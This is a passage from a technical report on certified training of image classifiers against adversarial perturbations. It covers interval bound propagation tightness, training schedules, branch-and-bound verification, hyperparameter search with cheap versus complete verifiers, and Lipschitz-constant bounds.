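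Their remedy has three parts. They draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the difference gain exactly 1. They also apply batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a stable mean and variance, after every layer. This counteracts IBP training's tendency to switch neurons off, which arises because a neuron that is inactive over the whole ball has an interval of zero width. A network with too many such neurons classifies poorly, and batch normalisation reduced the share that ended up inactive from about 91% to about 76%. Finally, early in training, they penalise intervals that grow too wide and an imbalance between active and inactive neurons.

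With all three, the CIFAR-10 network reached an average verified error of 65.58% at 8/255 after 160 epochs, compared with 67.01% for plain IBP training that also used full batch normalisation. Earlier methods took 2,000 to 3,200 epochs to reach between 66.6% and 68.4%. The new initialisation alone did not help, giving 67.63%.

These measures made certified training much faster, but a certified curve would probably still start flat. With the default initialisation, the intervals at the network's last layer were about 12 million times as wide as those at the input in the first epoch, and about 150,000 times as wide by the fourth. With the new initialisation, the factors were about 105,000 and 76,000. Intervals that wide are of little use for certifying an image at 8/255.

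### How IBP training tightens its own bounds

The absolute width of an interval does not show how much of it is error, since a network could really be that sensitive. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, therefore compare IBP's intervals with the narrowest possible ones. They call the ratio tightness:

τ = width of the narrowest correct interval / width of the IBP interval

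A value of 1 means that IBP gives the narrowest possible interval. For a network made only of linear layers, the width of the narrowest interval comes from multiplying the weight matrices together and then taking the absolute value of each entry, while IBP takes the absolute values in each matrix before multiplying.

In the small network above, for example, when both hidden units are active, increasing x₁ raises h₁ and h₂ equally and leaves the margin unchanged. IBP still counts both effects, which gives the margin a half-width of 4ε instead of 2ε and a tightness of 0.5. IBP is exact in a two-layer linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction.

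Random weights almost never satisfy this condition. Mao and colleagues show that, in a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons, tightness at initialisation is about √(π/2d). With 500 hidden neurons it is 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth. Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales both widths by the same factor. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues therefore makes the intervals narrower without making them more accurate, which helps with training more than with interpreting a certified curve.

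IBP training encourages tightness because wide intervals raise its loss, whereas ordinary and adversarial training have no such penalty. For linear networks, Mao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the gradients, a small training step that reduces the extra loss due to the intervals cannot lower the tightness. They also measured tightness in a four-layer ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10. After PGD training, it was 0.001 at ε = 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255, so the IBP intervals were roughly 1,000 and 140 times too wide. After IBP training, it was 0.803 and 0.977, respectively.

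This is why an IBP curve stays at zero for adversarially trained networks, however robust they are. The higher tightness from IBP training came with lower accuracy on unmodified images. At 2/255, accuracy was 63.0% after IBP training and 81.2% after PGD training. At 8/255, it was 42.2% and 69.3%. A complete verifier doesn't need such high tightness to certify images. At 2/255, it certified 57.7% of images for a network trained with SABR, which propagates smaller intervals during training, and 51.3% for the IBP-trained network, even though the SABR-trained network's tightness was only 0.182.

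Plotting tightness beside an IBP curve would help show whether a rise comes from greater robustness or only from tighter bounds. Mao and colleagues approximate tightness for ReLU networks from the weights and the pattern of active neurons at each image. On a small MNIST network, this approximation was within about 0.5% of the exact value at radii up to the 0.05 used in training. Comparing curves from networks of different depths requires particular care, because a deeper network starts with much looser bounds.

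### What IBP training achieved at first

Gowal and colleagues showed that a network could adapt to loose interval bounds during certified training, which researchers had widely assumed needed tighter bounds that take more computation. On a toy problem with two inputs, they plotted the interval bounds and the network's actual range of outputs at training steps 0, 200 and 800, and the gap between them narrowed steadily. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reached a verified error of 67.96%, down from the previous best of 78.22%.

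The training run behind that figure also used an extra loss on PGD-attacked images, as Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues. Without that loss, the verified error was 72.91%, so interval bounds alone account for only about half of the improvement.

Gowal and colleagues also trained the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and ε = 1/255. IBP certified 6.13% of the validation images (a verified error of 93.87%). A classifier that always gave the same answer would be certified on about 0.1%. The network correctly classified only 15.96% of the unmodified images, and 9.12% under a PGD attack. A complete verifier was too slow for a network of this size.

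On the smaller datasets, Gowal and colleagues could run a complete verifier. For their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP gave a verified error of 68.44% and the complete verifier gave 67.96%. At 2/255 the gap was much larger, with 55.88% for IBP and 49.98% for the complete verifier. This fits the later finding by Mao and colleagues that networks trained at larger radii have tighter bounds. For a network trained with IBP at 8/255, the curve of IBP bounds would be very close to the complete verifier's curve, but at 2/255 it would understate certified accuracy by about six points.

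### Rising radii and changing loss weights

Because the bounds are so loose at first, training on them at full radius from the start often fails. Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0 and slowly raise it to its final value. They also start with the ordinary loss alone and gradually bring in the certified loss, using

L = κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_certified

with κ falling from 1 to 0.5. Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch schedule spends one epoch at ε = 0, another 80 raising ε and the last 79 at the full radius.

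If the training code logs certified accuracy at the current ε, the curve mixes changes in the network with changes in the test. At ε = 0, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. As ε grows, images become harder to certify, so the curve may fall even while the network improves. Suppose the weights of the small network from earlier never change and ε rises by 0.02 per epoch. IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.02 after six epochs and −0.06 after seven, so the network loses its certificate only because ε grew. Anyone picking the checkpoint with the highest certified accuracy from such a curve would tend to pick one from the beginning of the run, when ε was smallest.

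Such a curve can be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with an earlier certified method while raising the perturbation radius ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. Verified error began to climb at about epoch 40, when ε was near 0.2. They suspect that the method restricts the network too strongly at large radii. They support this by showing that the weights in one layer stopped growing and then shrank slightly, while under CROWN-IBP they kept growing and verified error rose little. Without this evidence, the growing radius alone could have explained the rise in verified error.

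The loss weights cause a similar problem. If the ordinary loss is 1.0 and the certified loss is 2.0, lowering κ from 1 to 0.5 raises the total from 1.0 to 1.5 without any change in the network. CROWN-IBP training usually starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and shifts gradually to the plain IBP bound, so a curve of the blended bound would partly reflect the change of verifier.

The solution is to evaluate every checkpoint on the same held-out images, with the same verifier and at the same ε, whatever values training is using at the time. The evaluation radius should be the one that matters for the finished network, which is not always the final training radius. Gowal and colleagues trained at 0.4 to obtain their best MNIST network for ε = 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 they trained at 1.1 times the test radius. Certified accuracy at the full radius may stay at zero for much of the warm-up, so it makes sense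 to also record the certified loss and the certified accuracy at one or two smaller radii. Each extra radius requires only about two more forward passes per image.

Ordinary accuracy belongs on the same plot, particularly when runs use different loss weights. With CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues obtained a verified error of 66.94% when they left out the ordinary loss and 69.55% when its weight κ fell from 1 to 0.5. The run without the ordinary loss had higher certified accuracy but misclassified 54.02% of unmodified images, compared with 45.47% for the other run.

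### Following one network through provable training

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues came close to this kind of monitoring in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), where they followed an MNIST network through certified training and compared certificates with a statistical measure of robustness. The training method came from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) by Wong and Kolter, who also co-wrote the early-stopping papers. The outputs a network can produce from a ball of inputs can form a complicated set. Wong and Kolter enclose this set in a larger convex one, which is much easier to search, and train the network on the worst loss within it. Their bound works much like CROWN's, except that it cannot adapt the slope of the lower line to each ReLU, so it is often looser.

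Webb and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs in the ordinary way and then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's loss, saving a checkpoint after each epoch. They raised the training radius from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs of the second phase. At several checkpoints, they evaluated 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

Their own measure is the probability that a random perturbation from the ball causes an error. This can be far too small to estimate by simple sampling, so they break it into steps:

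1. Draw many random perturbations and compute the margin for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and record a factor of 0.1.
3. Copy these until the original number is restored, and move each copy around at random without letting its margin rise above the cut-off.
4. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the perturbations cause errors, then multiply the recorded factors by the share that do.

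If the running product falls below e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, the procedure stops and treats the probability as zero.

Wong and Kolter's method often failed to produce a certificate because it ran out of GPU memory. On this small network, that happened at radii 0.2 and 0.3 for every checkpoint, and at 0.1 for every checkpoint before epoch 32. The method needs more memory when more ReLUs can switch state within the ball, and many could do so early in training and at larger radii.

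| Epoch of certified training | Estimated probability of failure | Share certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Already negligible for most images at 0.1 | Out of memory at all three radii |
| About 20 | Starts to get worse at 0.3 | Out of memory at all three radii |
| 32 onwards | Available at all three radii | Available at 0.1 only |

During training, the estimated probability of failure fell at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 the network became less robust after about 20 epochs. A certificate at 0.1 could not have shown this decline even if it had been available, which is another reason to record bounds at more than one radius.

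From epoch 32, Wong and Kolter's certificates give a lower bound on the share of images that are robust at 0.1. The share with negligible estimated failure probability gives an upper bound, apart from sampling error. Webb and colleagues considered their failure probability measure more informative because it was available throughout training and engineers can lower its threshold at will, whereas the looseness of the certificate is unknown.

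But that upper bound can be very weak against a deliberate attacker. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose a network fails only when each pixel changes in its own particular direction, up for some and down for others. Such perturbations fill 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the ball, or about 10⁻²³⁶, so Webb and colleagues' procedure would treat the failure probability as zero. PGD follows the gradient and might find the failure in a single step. Gowal and colleagues' results suggest that the difference between random failures and attacks matters in practice. Their ordinarily trained MNIST network, which was larger than Webb and colleagues', had an error rate of 27.72% under PGD at radius 0.1. At that radius, random failures were already negligible for most of Webb and colleagues' images before certified training began. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure suits chance failures better than attacks.

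The procedure also needs a lot of computation. In a separate test on MNIST, Webb and colleagues got acceptable accuracy with 10,000 perturbations and 250 random moves for each, or 2.5 million forward passes per iteration. Each estimate took a few minutes, so 50 images at three radii would take several hours per checkpoint. IBP would need about 300 forward passes for the same 150 checks and would have fitted in memory at every epoch, but they did not include it in their comparison.

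## Choosing hyperparameters with cheap bounds and checking the winners in full

A curve recorded during training compares a network with earlier versions of itself. Tuning hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, requires comparing networks trained in different ways, and the verifier may handle some of them much better than others. Kaulen and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether certificates can guide the choice of hyperparameters. For each training method and dataset, they trained 300 networks, scored them all with incomplete verifiers, and ran a complete verifier only on the best. The incomplete verifiers' scores were often a good guide when comparing networks trained by the same method, especially at a larger radius, but they can rank networks trained by different methods in almost exactly the wrong order.

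### Training between attacks and interval bounds

Kaulen and colleagues compared four training methods. IBP and CROWN-IBP train on a bound that covers the whole perturbation ball. SABR and MTL-IBP combine interval bounds with attacks, which preserves more accuracy on unperturbed inputs but makes the networks harder to certify.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) introduced SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) in *Certified Training*. For each training image, SABR applies interval bounds only to a small box near the most harmful input that an attack can find.

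1. Run PGD over the ball of radius ε and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Set the radius of the small box to λε, where λ is a hyperparameter between 0 and 1.
3. Move the point back towards the original image until a box of that radius around it fits inside the ball.
4. Push the box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting loss.

SABR is the same as IBP training at λ = 1, where the box fills the ball, and becomes adversarial training as λ approaches 0.

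For example, in the two-input network from the previous section, IBP at ε = 0.2 gives a lower bound of −0.30 on the margin over the whole ball, although the true minimum is 0.10. One of the worst inputs is (0.3, 0.3). With λ = 0.25, the small box has radius 0.05 and its centre moves back to (0.35, 0.35). IBP then gives a lower bound of 0, which is much closer to the true minimum. But the SABR loss is no longer a guaranteed bound, since the worst input may lie outside the small box, so a separate verifier has to certify the network.

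In MTL-IBP, the weight α on the interval-bound loss plays the same role as λ. De Palma and colleagues hold α constant throughout training. On CIFAR-10, they saw the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy with α between 0.001 and 0.01 at ε = 2/255, and with α around 0.5 at ε = 8/255.

An engineer who tunes λ using fast-to-compute certificates can easily set it too high, as with α, because lowering λ loosens the interval bounds. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ ranging from 1 down to 0.0125 and verified each one with IBP, DeepPoly (an incomplete verifier much like CROWN), and a complete verifier. At λ = 1, all three certified nearly the same accuracy. As λ decreased, the accuracy certified by the complete verifier rose at first, because the networks were becoming more accurate, and fell only once λ was very small. The accuracy certified by IBP fell quickly.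 The accuracy certified by DeepPoly fell more slowly, but it did not show the initial rise either.

### How branch and bound settles an image

The complete verifiers in these studies all use branch and bound. They compute a fast lower bound on the margin and, if that bound is not positive, split the problem into cases that are easier to bound. An attack runs alongside and can end the search early by finding an input the network misclassifies.

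For the same two-input network at ε = 0.2, CROWN's lower bound on the margin is −0.10, so CROWN cannot certify the input. Only one ReLU, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has an uncertain state, so the verifier needs only one split, checking that ReLU's two states separately.

- If h₁ is active, the margin equals 2x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is at least 0.3, the margin is at least 0.10.
- If h₁ is inactive, the margin equals x₁ + x₂ − 0.5. Both inputs are at least 0.3, so again the margin is at least 0.10.

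Both cases have a positive bound, which proves the network robust at this input. In a larger network, a good bound can prove robustness for many combinations of states at once.

Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier of this kind, whose α has nothing to do with the α of MTL-IBP. For an uncertain ReLU, CROWN chooses the slope of the lower line, 0 or 1, by a simple rule. α,β-CROWN treats these slopes as adjustable numbers α and improves them by gradient steps. The β values let it use the information gained from a split. Suppose that on one branch a ReLU's input z is known to be at least 0. For any β ≥ 0, the margin on that branch is then at least as large as

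margin − βz

so a lower bound on this expression over the whole ball is also a lower bound on the margin for that branch. The verifier looks for the β that makes this bound highest.

How long this takes depends heavily on how many ReLUs are uncertain. Using interval bounds on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that on average 1.18% of ReLUs were uncertain in an IBP-trained network, 3.67% in a SABR network and 65.5% in a PGD-trained one. The SABR network still has few enough for branch and bound to work through. But when Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, gave a complete verifier 1,000 seconds per image on a PGD-trained network, it certified none of the first ten images.

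### Searching for a front instead of a winner

Certified training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so there is rarely a single best configuration. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both ordinary and certified accuracy and better on at least one. The configurations that no other dominates form the Pareto front. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one of the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained had 81.96% ordinary accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy. It dominates the SABR result that Müller and colleagues had published (79.24% and 62.84%), but not an MTL-IBP network with lower ordinary accuracy (79.10%) and slightly higher certified accuracy (64.61%), so an engineer would have to decide which accuracy matters more.

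Kaulen and colleagues searched for these fronts on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255 and on TinyImageNet at 1/255, with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture throughout. They used the same procedure for every method and tuned 12 to 14 hyperparameters in each, including the learning rate, the training radius, the warm-up length, and λ or α where the method has one.

1. Train ten networks with random settings and measure their ordinary and cheaply certified accuracy.
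2. Fit two statistical models that predict these accuracies for untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Train a network with the settings that promise the largest expected improvement to the front.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the run has trained 100 networks.
5. Do this with three random seeds and merge the three fronts.
6. Where the merged front has more than five configurations, group near-duplicates and keep one from each group at random.
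7. Run α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and draw the final front from the results.

The quick score in the first step comes from three verifiers, run in order of increasing computation. IBP runs first, CROWN-IBP takes the images that IBP could not certify, and CROWN takes the rest. The search also set minimum accuracies, which kept it from using trials on networks that are accurate but almost impossible to certify, or easy to certify but inaccurate. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the minimums were 60% ordinary accuracy and 40% certified accuracy as measured by these three verifiers.

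The procedure produced good networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a CROWN-IBP configuration reached 76.33% ordinary and 60.94% certified accuracy, where CTBENCH had reported 67.60% and 57.11%. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% and 30.67%, up from 35.97% and 27.73%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gains were mostly in ordinary accuracy, and all four methods performed similarly. These comparisons do not show how much the fast score contributed, because the search also covered a wider range of settings than earlier work had.

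### How well the cheap score ordered the finalists

For the networks that went through complete verification, Kaulen and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between cheap and complete certified accuracy. With n networks it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks, assuming no ties. The average over the twelve combinations of method and benchmark was 0.76. The last column below gives the lowest and highest certified accuracy among the configurations they list from each final front, which include both ends.

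| Benchmark | Training method | Networks | Rank correlation | Certified accuracy on the front (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 11 | 0.74 | 54.29 to 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 10 | 0.85 | 54.13 to 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 11 | 0.67 | 60.03 to 64.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 10 | 0.33 | 62.82 to 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 13 | 1.00 | 28.33 to 35.35 |
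| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 8 | 1.00 | 28.72 to 34.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 12 | 0.84 | 28.68 to 34.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 12 | 0.98 | 32.55 to 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 9 | 0.62 | 20.79 to 21.82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 5 | 0.70 | 20.71 to 22.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 7 | 0.39 | 23.13 to 28.86 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 2 | 1.00 | 30.45 to 30.67 |

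The high correlations at 8/255 fit the hyperparameters that the search selected there. The listed SABR configurations have λ between 0.3 and 0.5, and the MTL-IBP ones have α between 0.2 and 0.5, so interval bounds strongly influenced training and stayed fairly tight. At 2/255, λ was at most 0.03 and α was about 0.001 to 0.002. On TinyImageNet, λ was 0.001 to 0.002. With so little weight on the interval bounds, the looseness of the quickly computed score can vary a good deal between networks.

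How much a wrong order matters also depends on how widely the candidates' certified accuracies vary. The MTL-IBP front at 2/255 has the lowest correlation, but its ends are less than two points apart in certified accuracy, so choosing the wrong network would make little difference. The SABR front on TinyImageNet is more worrying, because its correlation is almost as low and its ends are nearly six points apart.

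Several of these correlations are based on very few networks. The perfect correlation for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet means almost nothing because it comes from two networks, which can only give 1 or −1. With ten networks, two unrelated orderings would have a correlation of 0.33 or more about one time in six.

The selection of networks is a more serious limitation. Every network in the table had already scored well on the fast bounds, and Kaulen and colleagues never ran the complete verifier on the others. They acknowledge that the correlations therefore give an incomplete picture. The correlation across all 300 networks could be higher, because obviously bad configurations would be easy to rank, or lower, if the fast bounds had eliminated networks whose robustness only a complete verifier can prove.

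One such network is the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH, which had 64.41% certified accuracy under complete verification at 2/255 but only 23.31% under CROWN-IBP. A search with a 40% minimum that relied on IBP and CROWN-IBP alone would have rejected it. The full CROWN pass in the third stage might have kept it, though CTBENCH gives no CROWN figure for that network. The faster score did no visible harm here, since Kaulen and colleagues' search led to an MTL-IBP network with 64.54% certified accuracy and about one point more ordinary accuracy than the CTBENCH network.

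### Comparing training methods

Networks from different training methods differ much more in how well they suit a verifier that uses little compute. To check their software, Kaulen and colleagues retrained one published configuration of each method on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The opening section described how CROWN and PGD gave conflicting results for the IBP and MTL-IBP networks from this test. The table below adds the other two networks, and its last column gives the certified accuracy reported in the original publications.

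| Training method | Ordinary accuracy (%) | CROWN certified (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Published certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35 | 53.21 | 57.50 | 52.85 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26 | 53.97 | 57.82 | 53.97 |
| SABR | 79.66 | 46.29 | 64.06 | 62.84 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04 | 50.09 | 68.76 | 63.24 |

PGD ranks the four methods in the published order, with MTL-IBP first and IBP last. CROWN moves the bottom two, IBP and CROWN-IBP, into the top two places, but keeps MTL-IBP ahead of SABR. The rank correlation with the published figures is 1 for PGD and −0.6 for CROWN.

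The published column needs careful reading because its figures are for the original networks and come from several kinds of verification. De Palma and colleagues verified MTL-IBP with OVAL, a branch-and-bound system, using α,β-CROWN for the bounds. Müller and colleagues verified SABR with MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound system. The IBP figure comes from Shi and colleagues, and Kaulen and colleagues treat it as the result of an incomplete verifier. The CROWN-IBP figure is for a different architecture with a longer training schedule. A complete verifier might therefore raise the two lower figures, though for the retrained networks the PGD results allow a rise of only about four points.

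The choice between MN-BaB and OVAL probably matters very little. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues ran both on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and the verifiers' results differed on only 15.

CTBENCH also makes the whole comparison cleaner by applying every check to the same six networks. Two of its training methods have not appeared earlier in this report. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and a PGD attack for the rest, and STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

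| Training method | IBP certified (%) | CROWN-IBP certified (%) | Complete verifier (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |

IBP ranks the networks in exactly the reverse of the complete verifier's order, a correlation of −1. CROWN-IBP gives tighter bounds, but its ranking is hardly better, with a correlation of −0.94. An engineer choosing by either bound would have discarded the MTL-IBP network first. Complete verification puts that network 8.4 points ahead of the IBP-trained one, but IBP underestimates it by 63.8 points and the IBP-trained network by only 1.8.

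The complete verifier's ranking of the networks is mostly certain for these test images, even though it leaves some images undecided. SABR is robust on at least 63.61% of the images and TAPS on at most 62.62%, so SABR is the more robust network at this radius. By the same reasoning, TAPS beats CROWN-IBP, and CROWN-IBP beats IBP. Only the order of MTL-IBP, STAPS and SABR is uncertain, because their ranges overlap.

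Attack accuracy gives the same ranking as the complete verifier in all six cases. However, this attack took substantial compute because it combined PGD with the counterexample search inside MN-BaB. The networks retrained by Kaulen and colleagues are better evidence for ordinary PGD. At 8/255, PGD ranked them almost as well, swapping only MTL-IBP and SABR, whose published figures differ by 0.31 points. CROWN ranked MTL-IBP last at that radius.

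Attacks cannot replace certificates in this kind of selection. All the networks in both tables had some training for certification, but CTBENCH also includes a network trained with PGD alone. Its attack accuracy at 2/255 is 72.41%, higher than any in the table. Choosing by attack accuracy would therefore select this network, even though complete verification failed on all ten images. It may well be the most robust of them, but an engineer who needs proofs could not use it.

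The gap between the certified accuracy from a fast bound and the accuracy under attack limits how much a complete verifier can add. For CTBENCH's IBP network, CROWN-IBP and the attack leave only 1.5 points undecided, so complete verification would change little. For MTL-IBP they leave 44 points undecided, and nearly all of those images turned out to be certifiable. When two candidates have very different gaps, the difference in their fast certified accuracies mostly reflects how easy they are to verify, so it makes sense to run the complete verifier on the one with the wide gap before discarding it.

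### The cost of checking the finalists

The running times give the clearest reason to use scores that are quick to compute. The figures below are for MTL-IBP, in hours on one H100 GPU, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Benchmark | Search with 300 trials (hours) | Networks fully verified | Complete verification (hours) | Average per image (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 240 | 10 | 1,310 | 47 |
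| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 340 | 12 | 390 | 12 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1,580 | 2 | 210 | 37 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verifying ten networks took more than five times as long as training all 300 candidates and scoring them with fast bounds. At the same rate, complete verification of all 300 would have taken about 39,000 hours, or four and a half years on one GPU. On TinyImageNet, training and scoring took longer than verification, because training is slower and the front had only two networks to verify.

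An average of 47 seconds per image also means that at most 4.7% of the images can have used the full 1,000 seconds. A shorter limit cuts off these few difficult images sooner and doesn't affect the easy ones. Kaulen and colleagues tried a limit of 100 seconds, which reduced the total from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but the totals fell by factors of about six and seven. The certified accuracies were somewhat lower, but most of the configurations on the front stayed the same. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the time.

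Reducing the number of trials hurt the results more. Fifty trials per seed were often enough to approximate the front well, but some important improvements appeared only after 75. Kaulen and colleagues therefore advise anyone short of compute to shorten the verification time limit before reducing the number of trials. They also suggest that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep extending the time limit to certify a few more images.

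Even the shorter limit is far too slow for a certified curve. At about 7.5 seconds per image, checking 1,000 held-out images would take about two hours, whereas training and scoring a network in the search took about 47 minutes. A check that long is practical for a handful of finalists but not after every epoch.

De Palma and colleagues limited the computation for tuning α differently, by running a slow check on very few images. They held out the last 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained networks with five values of α for each radius. On the first 100 held-out images, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class and computed a loss from the resulting bounds. They then selected the α with the smallest sum of this loss and the ordinary loss. Checking the nine rival classes one after another would take 3.75 hours per network. A loss suits such a small sample better than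 certified accuracy, which at 60% on 100 images has a standard error of about five points. With α chosen this way, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR had similar test results.

The computation needed for verification can also limit which networks are compared. In experiments on downscaled ImageNet images, De Palma and colleagues attempted complete verification only for networks with α of at least 0.05. They note that this favoured Exp-IBP over the other losses, because Exp-IBP puts less pressure on the bounds at a given α, and they suspect that smaller values of α would have produced better networks.

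### Tuning on test images and lucky seeds

When an engineer tunes hyperparameters on a set of images, each certificate for those images remains valid, but the share of them that is certified tends to be too high, because the search favours configurations that happen to do well on them. Tuning on the test set is still common in research on certified training. De Palma and colleagues did this in their main comparison, and so did Kaulen and colleagues, who call it clearly problematic.

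To estimate the effect of tuning on test images, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches with a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, then ran complete verification on the test set. The fronts tuned on test images strictly dominated the new ones for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier publications substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. However, some of the difference may arise because images held out for validation are not available for training.

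The effect was tiny when Rice and colleagues selected a checkpoint, but their candidates all came from one training run. A search over 300 separately trained networks creates far more opportunities for one to score well by chance.

Random seeds also contribute, because training the same configuration twice gives two different networks. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations on their CIFAR-10 fronts at 2/255 with three seeds each. Averaged over the seeds, some of these configurations dominated others, so they had not formed a true front. The largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points, and Kaulen and colleagues disregard smaller differences from earlier results. If the results of 100 equally good configurations varied by this much, the best would still appear about 1.25 points better than the average.

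The repeated runs in CTBENCH show the same effect on a small scale. Its main results use the same fixed seed as its tuning. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy falls from 64.41% in those results to an average of 64.00% over three seeds, and IBP's falls from 55.99% to 55.32%. SABR and TAPS do not drop. The averages for MTL-IBP and STAPS differ by only 0.04 points, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.27, so their order is essentially undetermined. The gap between SABR and IBP is more than seven points, which is far too large to be due to the choice of seed.

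How much this matters depends on whether the engineer will deploy the selected network or only reuse its configuration. The deployed network keeps whatever real robustness a lucky seed gave it, and the engineer can measure that on fresh images. An engineer who retrains the configuration on more data or at a larger scale should expect to lose that part of the advantage, and would do better to compare averages over several seeds for the last few candidates.

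## Tracking Lipschitz constants through training

Complete verification takes hours because it has to examine each image separately. A Lipschitz constant is a single number that limits how fast a network's scores can change anywhere, so computing it once per epoch gives a certificate for every image. But in ordinary networks, the standard bound on this number is far too high and can rise for reasons unrelated to robustness. The bound is worth logging mainly for networks designed to keep the constant small.

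### From the constant to a safe radius

Let f(x) be the vector of class scores that a network computes for input x. The network is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖₂

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. Both sides use Euclidean length, so the certificates cover ℓ2 balls and their radii are not comparable with the ℓ∞ radii above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one of them by 36 steps, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step.

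A perturbation of length ε moves the score vector by at most Lε. The margin falls fastest when the correct score drops and a rival's score rises by the same amount. Each can then change by Lε/√2, which lowers the margin by √2 · Lε. The prediction is therefore safe for every perturbation shorter than

m(x) / (√2 · L)

For the cat picture with a margin of 1.2, this gives a radius of 0.85 if L is 1 and 0.085 if L is 10.

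In the two-input network from the earlier sections, the hidden layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which multiplies the distance between any two inputs by √2. The ReLUs never increase a distance, so if h₂ and h₁ are the scores of the two classes, the Lipschitz constant L is at most √2. The margin of 0.5 then gives a certified radius of 0.5/(√2 · √2) = 0.25. No certificate could give a larger radius here, because lowering x₂ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the margin to zero.

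### Bounding the constant with spectral norms

Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, so engineers usually multiply the constants of its layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU it is 1. A plain chain of k linear layers with ReLUs between them therefore satisfies

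L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖Wₖ‖₂

Power iteration finds each spectral norm as follows.

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and rescale the result to length 1, giving u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and rescale the result to length 1, giving a new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the length of Wv stops changing. That length is the spectral norm.

Each round brings v closer to the direction that W stretches most. One round over all layers takes about as much computation as passing a single image forwards and backwards through the network. Fifty rounds therefore take about 100 passes, however many images the engineer certifies. The forward passes that measure ordinary accuracy also provide the margins. Checking 1,000 images with IBP takes about 20 times as much computation as the fifty rounds. Starting from the previous epoch's v reduces the number of rounds needed.

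Power iteration approaches the true spectral norm from below, so stopping it too early gives an underestimate and makes the certificate unsound. A small error hardly matters on a learning curve, but a guarantee needs a converged value with some allowance for error.

The product of spectral norms can also be far higher than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about a million.

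### How the bounds grow in ordinary training

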